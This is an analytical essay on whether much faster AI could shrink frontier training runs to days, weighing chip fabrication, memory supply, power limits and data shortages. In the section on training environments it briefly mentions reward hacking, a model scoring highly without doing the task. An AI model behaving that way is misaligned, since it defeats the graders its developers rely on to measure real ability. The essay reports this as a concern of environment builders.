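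Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts are fit for manufacture. How much better they are than a commercial tool's is unclear, because outsiders can't repeat the comparison on Google's confidential designs. The answer matters little for training times. If floorplanning takes three months of a two-year design, eliminating it would make the design process only 1.14 times as fast.

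Ricursive therefore wants to automate the rest of chip design. Sequoia asks what would happen if design took days, and cites reports that a delay of several months to Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs could cost more than $10 billion in revenue, so chip companies have a strong reason to buy such a system if it works. But each round of the loop Ricursive hopes for would still have to wait for a factory to make the chips.

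### If design took no time at all

If a singularity-level AI could instantly produce a finished layout for a new training chip, and the later steps took as long as they did for Jalapeño and Rubin, the first chips would reach the lab after three to six months. The first systems would reach a data centre after 10 months at Rubin's pace, or about 13 at Jalapeño's.

Training a frontier model takes many more chips than that. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs for GPT-6 Astra. Shan and colleagues say that OpenAI's next goal for Jalapeño is 100 megawatts, and that 128 chips with their host computers draw about 160 kilowatts. At that rate, 100 megawatts would power about 80,000 chips. If production increases during 2027 as planned, OpenAI would pass 100,000 chips 14 to 25 months after tape-out. A company with Nvidia's experience and existing orders might do it in about a year.

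Jalapeño takes about three years to go from concept to large-scale production. Removing the year of design would leave two years, making the cycle 1.5 times as fast. Even if the design would otherwise have taken two years, instant design would only double the speed.

Reliable AI designs could save much more time. Companies test samples before ordering chips in large numbers because a mistake in a large order is expensive. If everyone involved trusted the layout completely, the factory could start mass production on the first day. Fabrication and packaging would take three to six months and installation perhaps one or two more, so the developer could have its 100,000 chips in four to eight months. The three-year cycle would then be 4.5 to 9 times as fast.

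That would take a great deal of trust. Better simulation would catch more mistakes in the logic, but some faults come from manufacturing, such as a package that warps as it heats up or a layout that yields too few working chips. One such fault delayed Nvidia's Blackwell by reducing the number of working chips per wafer. An AI would need very accurate models of the factory to predict these problems, and the data to build those models belongs to companies that guard it closely.

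A chip loop that takes at least four months is also far slower than training in days. The developer might finish a three-day run on its new chips and then wait months for the next ones. The developer could overlap the generations, as OpenAI already does. OpenAI's second chip is well into development and a third is taking shape, though the first is not yet in service. HotHardware reports that the second is due in 2028, with yearly updates after that. As with staggered training runs, new chips would come more often, but each design would start without results from the one before it.

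### Wafers and memory for 100,000 chips

Making 100,000 chips takes relatively little silicon. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 60 dies of Jalapeño's size, so with no defects the factory would need around 1,600 wafers for the main dies. If defects left only a third of the dies working, it would need about 5,000 wafers, while large factories process tens of thousands a month.

The memory needs far more wafers than the main dies. Each Jalapeño has six HBM stacks of 36 gigabytes, and stacks of that capacity normally contain 12 memory dies, so 100,000 chips would need 600,000 stacks, or 7.2 million memory dies. Tom's Hardware gives the size of a stack as about 11 by 11 millimetres, and roughly 525 dies of that size fit on a wafer. The memory would therefore take around 14,000 wafers if no dies were defective, more than eight times as many as the main dies. Even a much better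 design for the main die would barely reduce that number unless the chip also needed less memory.

Nvidia's plans for OpenAI show that the industry can deliver such quantities, since the 400,000 GPUs that Jensen Huang said would come next need even more memory. But those chips already have buyers. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Сэм Альтман провёл переговоры с Samsung, SK hynix и TSMC* (2026), reports a forecast by the market researcher TrendForce that the average price of HBM may rise by 121% in 2027. TrendForce attributes this to limited supply and a growing share of the more expensive HBM4, which Jalapeño uses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, travelled to South Korea and Taiwan to meet the heads of memory, chip and server manufacturers.

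Memory supply is a much tighter constraint for a three-day run. Training another Astra in three days would take at least three to four million of today's GPUs. If each needed as much memory as Jalapeño, together they would require 420,000 to 560,000 memory wafers before any losses. A developer would have to outbid most of the industry for them or wait for manufacturers to build new factories. The claim therefore depends on the AI making each chip do many times more work with about the same amount of silicon and memory.

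The chips also need a data centre to run in. On December 1, 2026, CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* carried a report that OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips in a leased data centre. At 160 kilowatts per 128 chips, that is about 240,000 chips. The owner was still negotiating billions of dollars in loans for the building, at interest rates in the high teens.

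### What AI could change in the factory

None of these cases includes a measurement of AI speeding up fabrication, so what a singularity-level AI could do there is largely guesswork. Some of the delay looks avoidable. Wafers spend much of their time in the factory waiting for a free machine, and manufacturers already move urgent batches to the front of the queue. An AI that scheduled the machines better or predicted breakdowns could shorten the wait for all batches. R&D World magazine reports that SK hynix has followed Samsung and TSMC in building a detailed simulation of its factories. An AI would need this kind of simulation to test changes safely.

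Increasing the share of dies that work is another way to get more chips quickly. If a new design starts with 40% working dies and an AI raises this to 80%, the same number of wafers yields twice as many working chips. Engineers normally make such improvements over many months by finding the causes of defects and adjusting the process. An AI could analyse each batch almost instantly, but it would have to wait weeks or months to see how its adjustments affected the next one.

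Designers can also avoid repeating the whole process. The transistors go onto a wafer first and the wires that connect them go on top, so a manufacturer can keep a stock of half-finished wafers and change only the wiring. Engineers already correct some bugs this way. A singularity-level AI might design a family of chips around one shared transistor layer and produce a new version every few weeks. Each version would be less efficient than a chip designed from scratch, because the positions of its transistors would be fixed.

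FPGAs go furthest in this direction, since they skip fabrication altogether. Verkor's results give an idea of how much speed this sacrifices. Its agents designed an encryption circuit twice, once for an FPGA and once as a layout for a 7-nanometre chip. According to the design tools' timing, the FPGA version could process a little over 100 gigabits per second and the chip version over 400. Training requires an enormous amount of arithmetic, so a developer would probably do better with the GPUs it already has than with a perfectly customised FPGA.

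New factories would take longest. They need thousands of specialised machines, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest features of leading-edge chips. A singularity-level AI could plan the construction and help suppliers design simpler machines, and robots might do some of the building. But a new factory still couldn't produce wafers until its equipment was built, delivered and calibrated, and Forethought estimates that new factories would take years.

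## Physical measurement: the energy and power a short run needs

A training run's energy is the total electricity its chips use, and its power is the rate at which they use it. A shorter run on equally efficient hardware uses the same energy but needs proportionally more power. Cutting both the time and the power is therefore much harder than cutting either alone.

### The same energy in less time

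Suppose a training run draws 150 megawatts for 90 days, which is what 100,000 chips would draw at 1.5 kilowatts each. Over 2,160 hours it uses 324 gigawatt-hours (GWh). To finish in three days on the same kind of hardware, the developer would have to supply the same energy in 72 hours, which requires 4.5 gigawatts of power.

Now suppose the developer wants to finish in three days on 15 megawatts, a tenth of the original power. Three days at 15 megawatts supply 1.08 GWh, so the developer must train the model with 1/300 of the original energy. The shorter time accounts for a factor of 30 and the lower power for a factor of 10.

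GPT-6 Astra's cluster probably needed more than 150 megawatts. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) puts the power of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at 1,000 to 1,400 watts each. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, GPUs account for about 40% of the power in an AI data centre. At those rates, 100,000 GPUs would need 250 to 350 megawatts. Finishing 90 days of their work in three would take 7.5 to 10.5 gigawatts.

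The 324 GWh of electricity costs $32 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses for American industry. That is small next to the press estimate of $500 million to $1 billion for Astra's GPU time. The harder problem is finding a site that can deliver 4.5 gigawatts, and another use for the site after the three-day run.

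### Splitting up the factor of 300

The energy of a run follows from two numbers:

**energy = total FLOP ÷ FLOP achieved per joule**

Better training methods reduce the total FLOP. At Epoch AI's central estimate of threefold algorithmic progress a year, two years would cut the FLOP by a factor of 9 and leave a factor of 33 for the hardware. If the 50-fold saving that Magic reported carried over to frontier models, the hardware would need to supply only a factor of 6. Both figures apply only if the developer retrains a model of the same ability.

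The number of operations per joule is much lower in practice than on a chip's data sheet. Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second on 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. Epoch AI estimates that each H100 needs 1,700 watts once the other processors, network, cooling and power distribution are included. At 40% utilization, the site gets about 2.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, a sixth of the chip's peak.

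An AI that kept every chip fully busy and eliminated all power use outside the chips could therefore cut the energy a run needs by up to a factor of 6 without designing a new chip. No real site would achieve all of this, and idle chips draw less power than busy ones, so the gain from higher utilization is smaller than calculated. A factor of 2 seems reasonable to hope for.

### How fast chips are becoming more efficient

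Epoch AI (2024) found that leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) compared the best Nvidia data-centre GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025. They calculated that 16-bit performance per watt grew 55.4% a year, while memory bandwidth per watt grew only 19.4%. Their performance figure is higher than Epoch AI's partly because Epoch AI includes other makers' hardware.

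At 40% a year, chips alone would take 17 years to become 300 times as efficient. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the combined gain would reach 300-fold in about four years. So if both trends last and the run can be split up well enough, a developer might be able to retrain a model of today's ability in three days on 15 megawatts by around 2030, without help from a singularity-level AI.

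Most of the past gains didn't come from better transistors. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, reports that the energy efficiency of Nvidia's chips rose 1,250-fold in 12 years and the speed of a single chip about 5,000-fold. He divides the gains roughly as follows:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter number formats, from 32 bits down to 4 | 32 |
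| Instructions that do many operations at once | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing processes, from 28 to 4 nanometres | 3 |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 |
| Larger chips | 2 |

These factors multiply to 4,800, so they account for the gain in speed. Larger chips did not in themselves improve efficiency. Better manufacturing contributed only about 10% a year.

Two of the biggest sources of gains in chip energy efficiency are largely used up. On an older process, fetching an instruction and its data uses about 30 picojoules, while a single 16-bit multiply-and-add uses 1.5, so early chips spent 20 times as much energy on overhead as on arithmetic. Instructions that multiply whole blocks of a matrix spread the overhead across many operations, reducing it to about 22% of the arithmetic energy. Eliminating the rest would save less than a fifth of the total. Number formats have already shrunk from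 32 bits to 4, and two more halvings would reach a single bit. Dally expected about a further tenfold gain from better number formats, sparsity and data movement together.

Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, is about 3.5 times as fast as the Blackwell GPU in Nvidia's GB200 system at 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, but only 1.6 times as fast at 16-bit. Rubin draws 1,800 to 2,300 watts, depending on the setting. Per watt, it is therefore 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast as Blackwell at 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic and roughly level with it at 16-bit. From the H100 in 2022 to Rubin, 8-bit performance per watt has grown by about 30% a year.

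Nvidia's advertised gains are often much larger. Its *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* is about running finished models as AI agents. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) examines an earlier claim of a tenfold gain per megawatt, based on tests by the cloud company CoreWeave. The comparison used year-old software for the older GPUs. Rubin's lead over the GB300 system with July 2026 software was about twofold at ordinary speeds and fourfold at 200 tokens per second per user. Gains like these would save energy in reinforcement learning, but they don't carry over directly to pretraining.

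### Training with four-bit numbers

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so rounding errors are large. Over millions of updates, these errors can push the weights in the wrong direction. Developers reduce this risk by giving each small block of numbers its own scale and by choosing rounding methods whose errors cancel out on average.

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes the longest of these tests, in which a 12-billion-weight model was trained on 10 trillion tokens in Nvidia's 4-bit format. The model had almost the same error as an 8-bit version throughout, though it was slightly worse at coding. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues compared several 4-bit methods on models with 8 billion and 30 billion weights. With the best method, the final training losses were within 1.2% and 0.81%, respectively, of those of the 16-bit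 versions.

Those results depended on keeping the last 15% of the layers in 16-bit. When Agrusa and colleagues used 4-bit arithmetic in every layer of the smaller model, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. Methods that ended up worse often looked better at first, and the ranking didn't settle until well after 150 billion tokens. So an AI looking for a better number format would need long experiments to test its ideas.

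The exception for a few layers is expensive on Rubin, because its 16-bit arithmetic is almost nine times slower than its 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia gives specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs. This table uses them to calculate what a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about Astra's size, would need at 40% utilization:

| Arithmetic | Energy | Power for a three-day run |
|---|---|---|
| All 16-bit | 434 GWh | 6.0 GW |
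| All 8-bit | 99 GWh | 1.4 GW |
| 85% 4-bit, 15% 16-bit | 107 GWh | 1.5 GW |
| All 4-bit | 50 GWh | 0.7 GW |

The mixed run uses slightly more energy than the 8-bit one. A developer could probably do better by running the sensitive layers in 8-bit, but Agrusa and colleagues didn't report testing that. Limited bandwidth might also push utilization below 40% in so short a run.

Even the all-4-bit run needs 46 times as much power as the 15-megawatt target, and the 8-bit run needs 92 times as much.

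### What physics allows

Nearly all of today's processors use CMOS, a technology in which pairs of transistors switch on and off to represent ones and zeros. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient CMOS chips could become before reaching physical limits. They considered three ways a chip turns electricity into heat.

**Switching transistors.** In conventional logic, erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. This lower bound, known as Landauer's principle, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times more to hold its state reliably against random thermal motion. Ho and colleagues allow between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch.

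One operation takes many switches. A simple 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at any one time. The circuits that control the multiplier could raise the number of switches from 30 to 3,000. At the middle of both ranges, switching alone would allow about 1.9 × 10¹⁶ four-bit operations per joule.

**Charging wires.** Sending a signal along a wire means charging it up, and the chip loses that energy as heat. Ho and colleagues use this formula:

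**energy per operation = capacitance per metre × length of each wire × number of wires × voltage²**

Smaller transistors shorten the wires, but their capacitance per metre has barely changed in 15 years. Lowering the voltage helps most, because halving it cuts the energy to a quarter. Today's chips use roughly 0.7 volts. Much below 0.1 volts, a transistor that is off lets through nearly as much current as one that is on, and the circuit makes too many errors.

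Moving data farther takes far more energy. In Ho and colleagues' figures, a 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules, while fetching one bit from external memory uses about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses about as much energy as 500 operations. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey of AI chips, likewise finds that moving data uses more energy than arithmetic.

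**Leakage.** Transistors leak a little current even when they are off. With older transistors, leakage in a chip the size of an H100 could have reached about 520 watts. Newer ones, with the gate wrapped around a raised fin of silicon, cut it to around a hundredth of a watt, so Ho and colleagues leave it out of the final estimate.

They combined the other two energy uses by drawing thousands of random values from the plausible ranges. The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, which is 207 times the efficiency of an H100, assuming that a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a four-bit one. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 5 either way, which gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times the efficiency of an H100.

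The 300-fold target is a little above the central estimate. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that CMOS chips could improve that much over the H100. They could improve over Rubin by about 130-fold to 170-fold at 16-bit precision and 240-fold to 310-fold at 4-bit. There is more room to improve at 4-bit because real chips gain less from lower precision than the theory allows.

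The estimate is also optimistic because Ho and colleagues mainly count the energy used by wires inside the arithmetic unit. They leave out most of the energy a training cluster needs to move data to and from memory and between chips.

Still, chips needn't supply the whole factor of 300. If better methods supplied a factor of 9 and a more efficient site a factor of 2, chips would have to become only about 17 times as efficient, which is well within the estimated limits. The physical limits therefore allow a model of today's ability to be trained in three days on 15 megawatts. They leave much less room for another improvement of that size, because a second 300-fold gain in the efficiency of conventional chips is almost certainly impossible.

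### Other kinds of hardware

Ho and colleagues exclude optical, analogue and reversible computers from their calculation, so their limit doesn't apply to these machines. A singularity-level AI might get one of these to work much better than people have. Each has a drawback that a comparison with GPUs has to include.

Analogue chips can store a model's weights as electrical conductances. Applying a voltage then produces a current equal to the voltage times the weight, and currents that meet on a wire add up. The chip can therefore multiply by a matrix of weights without fetching them from memory. But the results are noisy, and converting them back into digital numbers takes energy. Training is harder than running a finished model because the chip must also keep making very small, accurate changes to the weights.

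Optical computers multiply numbers by changing the intensity or phase of light. The light loses little energy as it travels, but lasers, detectors and conversions to and from electronic signals all use power. If GPUs use 40% of the site's power and half of that goes to arithmetic, an optical chip that used no energy for arithmetic would reduce the site's power use by only 20%.

Reversible circuits recover much of the energy that an ordinary circuit loses after each switch. They also avoid Landauer's bound if they don't erase information. Ho and colleagues consider them very hard to build in CMOS, partly because signals have to arrive at carefully matched times. The circuits save energy by switching slowly, so a developer who wanted a short run would need many more of them.

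Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance, but typically must be kept at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. Even a perfect refrigerator needs about 74 joules of work to remove one joule of heat at that temperature, and real ones need several times more. Cooling an ordinary irreversible computer doesn't get around Landauer's bound, because refrigeration uses up the energy saved.

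For training, the most useful measurement would be the total electricity needed to bring a language model to a given loss, including memory, conversion and cooling. Efficiency figures for isolated multiplications can't replace it. GPUs and Google's TPUs have been used in real training runs for years, including those of all the frontier models listed earlier. These clusters already use light, but for communication. Chu and colleagues describe a version of Nvidia's Spectrum-6 network switch that converts electrical signals to light inside the chip package, though they expect the version with separate optical plugs to be more common. Optical links could reduce the energy used to move data long before anyone trains a frontier model on an optical processor.

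### Power at the largest sites

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment in November. Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene about 824. Epoch AI expects about 80% of such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Cooling and other overheads add roughly 20% to 40% to the power used for computing.

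The round-number example needs 4.5 gigawatts, more than these three sites have together. Epoch AI expects the largest site by 2028, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, to have about half that. But a three-day run of Astra's size would need around 1.4 gigawatts if it used 8-bit arithmetic on Rubin GPUs. Fairwater Wisconsin could power that run if Microsoft filled the site with chips at least as efficient as Rubin GPUs.

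Developers could also combine several sites. AI data centres worldwide had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Distance is a bigger problem when the run is short. With batches of 16 million tokens, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 3.6 million steps, so finishing in three days leaves 72 milliseconds per step. A signal takes 20 milliseconds to travel through fibre to a site 2,000 kilometres away and back, and transferring substantial amounts of data adds to that. Larger batches, or methods that let the sites exchange results less often, would ease this problem.

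Building more capacity takes years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a build time of about 2.1 years for a gigawatt-scale data centre. Epoch AI counts from visible land clearing, so this excludes the time spent finding a site and arranging its power supply. If the electricity has to come from new gas or solar plants, Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a rapid expansion would take three to five years from the decision to build. It has since argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. A singularity-level AI might speed up the planning, but crews or robots would still have to build the site and install its equipment.

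A finished site can host one short run after another, so the developer doesn't need a new one for each model unless the models keep growing. Training computation for frontier models currently rises about fivefold a year and hardware efficiency about 1.4-fold, so the power needed for a three-day frontier run rises about 3.6-fold. The record for power at a single site grows more slowly, doubling every ten months, or 2.3-fold a year. For three-day runs to keep pace with that record, efficiency would have to rise about 2.2-fold a year, and at that rate chips would use up a 207-fold headroom in about seven years.

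## Evidence on data: what a faster run would learn from

Even with enough chips and power for a three-day run, a developer needs data to train the model on. By the Chinchilla rule, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about the size of GPT-6 Astra's, processes 58 trillion tokens. To finish in three days, it would have to process more than 200 million tokens per second.

Training doesn't use text up, so a developer can train another model as capable as today's on the data it already has. New data becomes important when the next model is larger or has to learn something the old data doesn't cover.

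Tom Davidson's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) divides possible data shortages into quantity, quality and coverage. More quantity means more of the same, such as extra Wikipedia articles. Higher quality means better demonstrations of the same skills, such as an expert's worked solutions to hard mathematics problems. Wider coverage means adding skills that the data lacks. For example, a developer may have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built them.

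### The stock of human text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated) estimates that the indexed web held about 510 trillion tokens of text in 2024, with a 95% confidence interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The estimate comes from multiplying the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by the average amount of text on a page.

Much of this text is junk, and they think developers can use only 10% to 40% of what remains after removing duplicates. But training on good text several times can be as useful as having three to five times as much of it. After both adjustments, they expect an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens in 2028, enough for a run about 50 times the size of Astra's.

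The largest training sets in 2024 contained around 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would contain 58 trillion in 2026, the same as the Chinchilla figure for Astra. Both numbers are estimates, and developers often train on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

If the computation used for frontier runs keeps growing fivefold a year, human text will run short about two and a half years after Astra. Faster training could make this happen sooner. If each new model used five times as much computation as the last, the third model after Astra would need more than the effective stock of text.

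People write far too slowly to keep up with training runs that take days. They uploaded 180 trillion to 500 trillion tokens to the internet in 2024, and at that rate the whole world would need six weeks to four months to write enough for one Astra-sized run. Images and video could add a lot, though video may do little for a model's reasoning. Epoch AI estimated that the total would reach 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens by 2030, counting an image or a second of video as about 22 tokens.

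### Training on the same text again

According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), experiments from 2023 found that training on the same dataset for up to four passes was nearly as good as training on new text, but the benefit of further passes fell quickly. With too many passes, a model overfits, meaning it memorises the training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) investigated how much a model could learn from a fixed dataset if computation were unlimited. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion weights on only 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, making more passes over the data or adding more weights eventually made the models worse. Much stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, prevented this, with the larger models needing about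 30 times the usual amount.

The team then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which worked better than training one larger model. Extrapolating to unlimited computation, they estimate that the full method would reach the same loss as the ordinary one with less than a fifth of the data. They also distilled eight models into one of the original size and kept 83% of the gain from averaging. This approach suits short runs because the separate models can train at the same time without exchanging corrections.

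Getting the most out of a single model takes much longer. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights on a billion tokens, adjusting both the batch size and the number of passes. The largest model did best with batches of about 260,000 tokens, an eighth of the largest size tested, and kept improving for 20 passes instead of 8. The noisier corrections from small batches probably reduce memorising, but small batches also require many more steps, one after another. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text could need more than 20 years to approach its best result.

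A three-day run needs very large batches, which conflict with this way of stretching the data. Min narrowed the gap in loss between small and large batches by about 40%, partly by regrouping the documents before every pass. Other attempts to get the benefits of small batches from large ones brought no consistent improvement. The 20-year figure is a long extrapolation from small models, but it suggests that repeated data helps less in a faster run.

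### Text written by models

The number of chips a developer can supply limits how fast models can write new training text. At 700 tokens per second, Jalapeño's tested speed for a single user, about 320,000 parallel streams of text would produce 58 trillion tokens in three days.

Writing *good* text takes more computation. Epoch AI considers a new model trained with ten times the computation of the older model that writes its data. To write good enough text, the older model reasons step by step, producing perhaps ten tokens for every one the developer keeps. By the Chinchilla rule, it has about a third as many weights as the new model, and writing a token takes two FLOP per weight. Each kept token therefore takes 2 × ⅓ × 10, or nearly seven, FLOP per weight of the new model to write, about the same as the six FLOP per weight needed to train on it.

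Synthetic data would roughly double the computation. If the developer had to wait for its newest model to write the data, a three-day run would become six days of work on the same chips. Epoch AI called this estimate very speculative in 2024, because nobody had shown the technique working at scale in frontier pretraining.

The method works best where software can check the results, as in mathematics and programming. Imperfect checks become a serious problem when the questions are hard. Suppose a model answers one question in 1,000 correctly, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. About ten wrong answers then get through for each correct one, and generating more answers doesn't change this ratio.

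Davidson writes that, with current methods, training on purely synthetic text often works less well than training on a mix that includes some human text, though he gives no measurements. Repeatedly training on model-written text can also cause model collapse, in which rare facts and unusual phrasings gradually disappear. Synthetic text is weakest on coverage, since a model can't write down facts that neither it nor its sources contain.

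### Environments for practice

Developers increasingly train models through practice as well as on text. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes a manager at the data company Scale AI who said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from less than a quarter six months earlier.

A reinforcement learning environment is software in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores each attempt. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a vendor that builds a copy of PowerPoint and hires consultants and designers to write the scoring rules for a good slide deck. For programming tasks, vendors buy companies' old code, including the bugs and the engineers' fixes.

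ChinaTalk attributes the whole improvement from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 to post-training. If that is right, a developer with enough new tasks can release a better model without repeating pretraining.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI. A task typically cost $200 to $2,000, while a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack cost about $300,000. Simpler copies of websites cost about $20,000 each. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of them, which it can reuse for later models. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, enough for 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each.

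Training on cheap tasks can waste a lot of computation. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assume that a model makes 64 attempts at each task and writes 500,000 tokens per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, that costs $480 per task, or $2,400 if the task is used in five training runs. They conclude that a developer shouldn't economise on the task itself, but they have a financial interest in that conclusion because their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks.

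Tasks also have to be at the right difficulty. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing, because the training method compares better attempts with worse ones. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the model succeeded around 70% of the time. If a model improved 30 times as fast, its tasks would become too easy 30 times as fast.

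AI can already build some of these environments. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which one agent sets up the software, another writes the tests and a third writes the problem statement. *Agent World Model* (2026) reports on 1,000 fully synthetic environments that imitate everyday situations, with databases that record what the agent has done. Agents trained only in these environments did well on three benchmarks they hadn't trained for.

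In *GUI-GENESIS* (2026), agents got steadily better at using apps as the number of generated training environments rose from 240 to 969. But the test environments were synthetic too, so the trend may not hold for real apps.

Making good training environments is harder to automate than making many of them. Barber and Denain's interviewees complained about hastily generated websites full of bugs and worried about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for frontier developers, said in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that a shortage of human experts limits production. A singularity-level AI could probably take only hours to build and debug excellent environments for work done entirely on computers, but other kinds of work are harder to simulate.

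### Practice faster than real time

The best case for very fast training is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. It didn't need human games, because every game it played gave it new data.

A short program can simulate chess exactly, and each move takes almost no time. The rules determine who has won, so the score is always right. The system can also play thousands of games at once, against an opponent that improves as fast as it does. If 5,000 chips each finished one game a minute, they would play 1.2 million games in four hours. This kind of practice takes a lot of computation. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used about 100 times as much computation to simulate games for AlphaGo Zero, an earlier system that played Go, as to train its network.

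Mathematics has many of the same advantages when a proof checker can confirm an answer. Dwarkesh Patel calls such subjects "grindable" in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. A thousand agents can try to repair identical copies of a program, and the developer can see which changes worked. They can't all practise buying the same item on Amazon, because Amazon would block them, but they could practise on a good copy of the site.

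Nobody can simulate an election, a court case or a new business accurately enough for training. The real results may take months or years to arrive, and they depend on how other people react. The developer also can't go back, change one decision and see what would have happened.

Laboratory and physical work have similar limits. If a cell culture takes a week to grow, a thousand robots can grow a thousand cultures, but the first result still takes a week. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in which self-driving cars took decades to develop because safety and practical problems limited how quickly the cars could learn. Simulations can replace some of this practice, but somebody has to check them against the real world.

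### Davidson's case that data won't stop the loop

Davidson's argument is about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster on a roughly fixed stock of chips. He expects data to slow this process but would be surprised if that made it take more than twice as long.

He worries least about the quantity of data. Better software gets the same ability from less computation and less data, so the explosion doesn't depend on ever larger datasets. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment.

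Data quality is a bigger problem once AI surpasses the best human experts. Until then, developers can pay people to demonstrate their skills, as OpenAI reportedly did with more than 100 former investment bankers at about $150 an hour. After that, AI has to create better examples than any that exist. It can do this by thinking for longer, or by setting problems that are hard to solve but easy to check.

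Training data contains little about new techniques, a shortage Davidson calls the "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the Transformer thanks to millions of explanations, discussions and programs that people have written. If an AI invents a replacement, its successor will have almost nothing to read about it. An AI that had matched human researchers could fall behind them again on its own inventions. The AI could write a large and varied set of examples, but this would take time and computation.

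He argues that both problems slow every step by about the same proportion. In Forethought's example of an intelligence explosion, going from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI would take four months, and reaching superintelligence would take one more. With the data problems, these steps would take six months and one and a half months, so progress would still accelerate.

The long-term solution is sample efficiency, or learning more from each example. Davidson estimates that language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes, so the human brain shows that far more efficient learning is possible. Needing fewer tokens would also shorten training directly, provided the new method didn't need much more computation per token. For a model of a given size, a tenth of the tokens would mean a tenth of the arithmetic.

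With learning that efficient, AI could pick up other jobs from modest amounts of real experience. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience. Davidson expects high prices and exclusive deals to persuade the many companies that would otherwise refuse to share such recordings.

### The case that experience can't be skipped

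In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research won't quickly produce superintelligence in other fields. In his view, models get good at what they practise, and most work leaves no record to practise on. The internet has plenty of advice on negotiating, but far fewer step-by-step records of real negotiations. Learning a thousand times more from each example doesn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist. Programming is an exception, because the code people publish is the work itself.

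Reed doubts that simulation can supply the missing data. An AI can't accurately simulate work it doesn't yet understand, and high scores in a poor simulation may not reflect real improvement. On SWE-bench, a programming test, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Markets are even harder to simulate, because people reveal many of their preferences only when they choose between real products.

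He also expects a lack of data to slow AI research itself. Designing experiments, recognising promising ideas and running enormous clusters all require experience that people have rarely written down. He told Transformer that even if every employee at the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would need months of recordings before they could begin, and their first attempt to learn from them would fail. Many such delays could lengthen the explosion by several years.

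### The premises behind each argument

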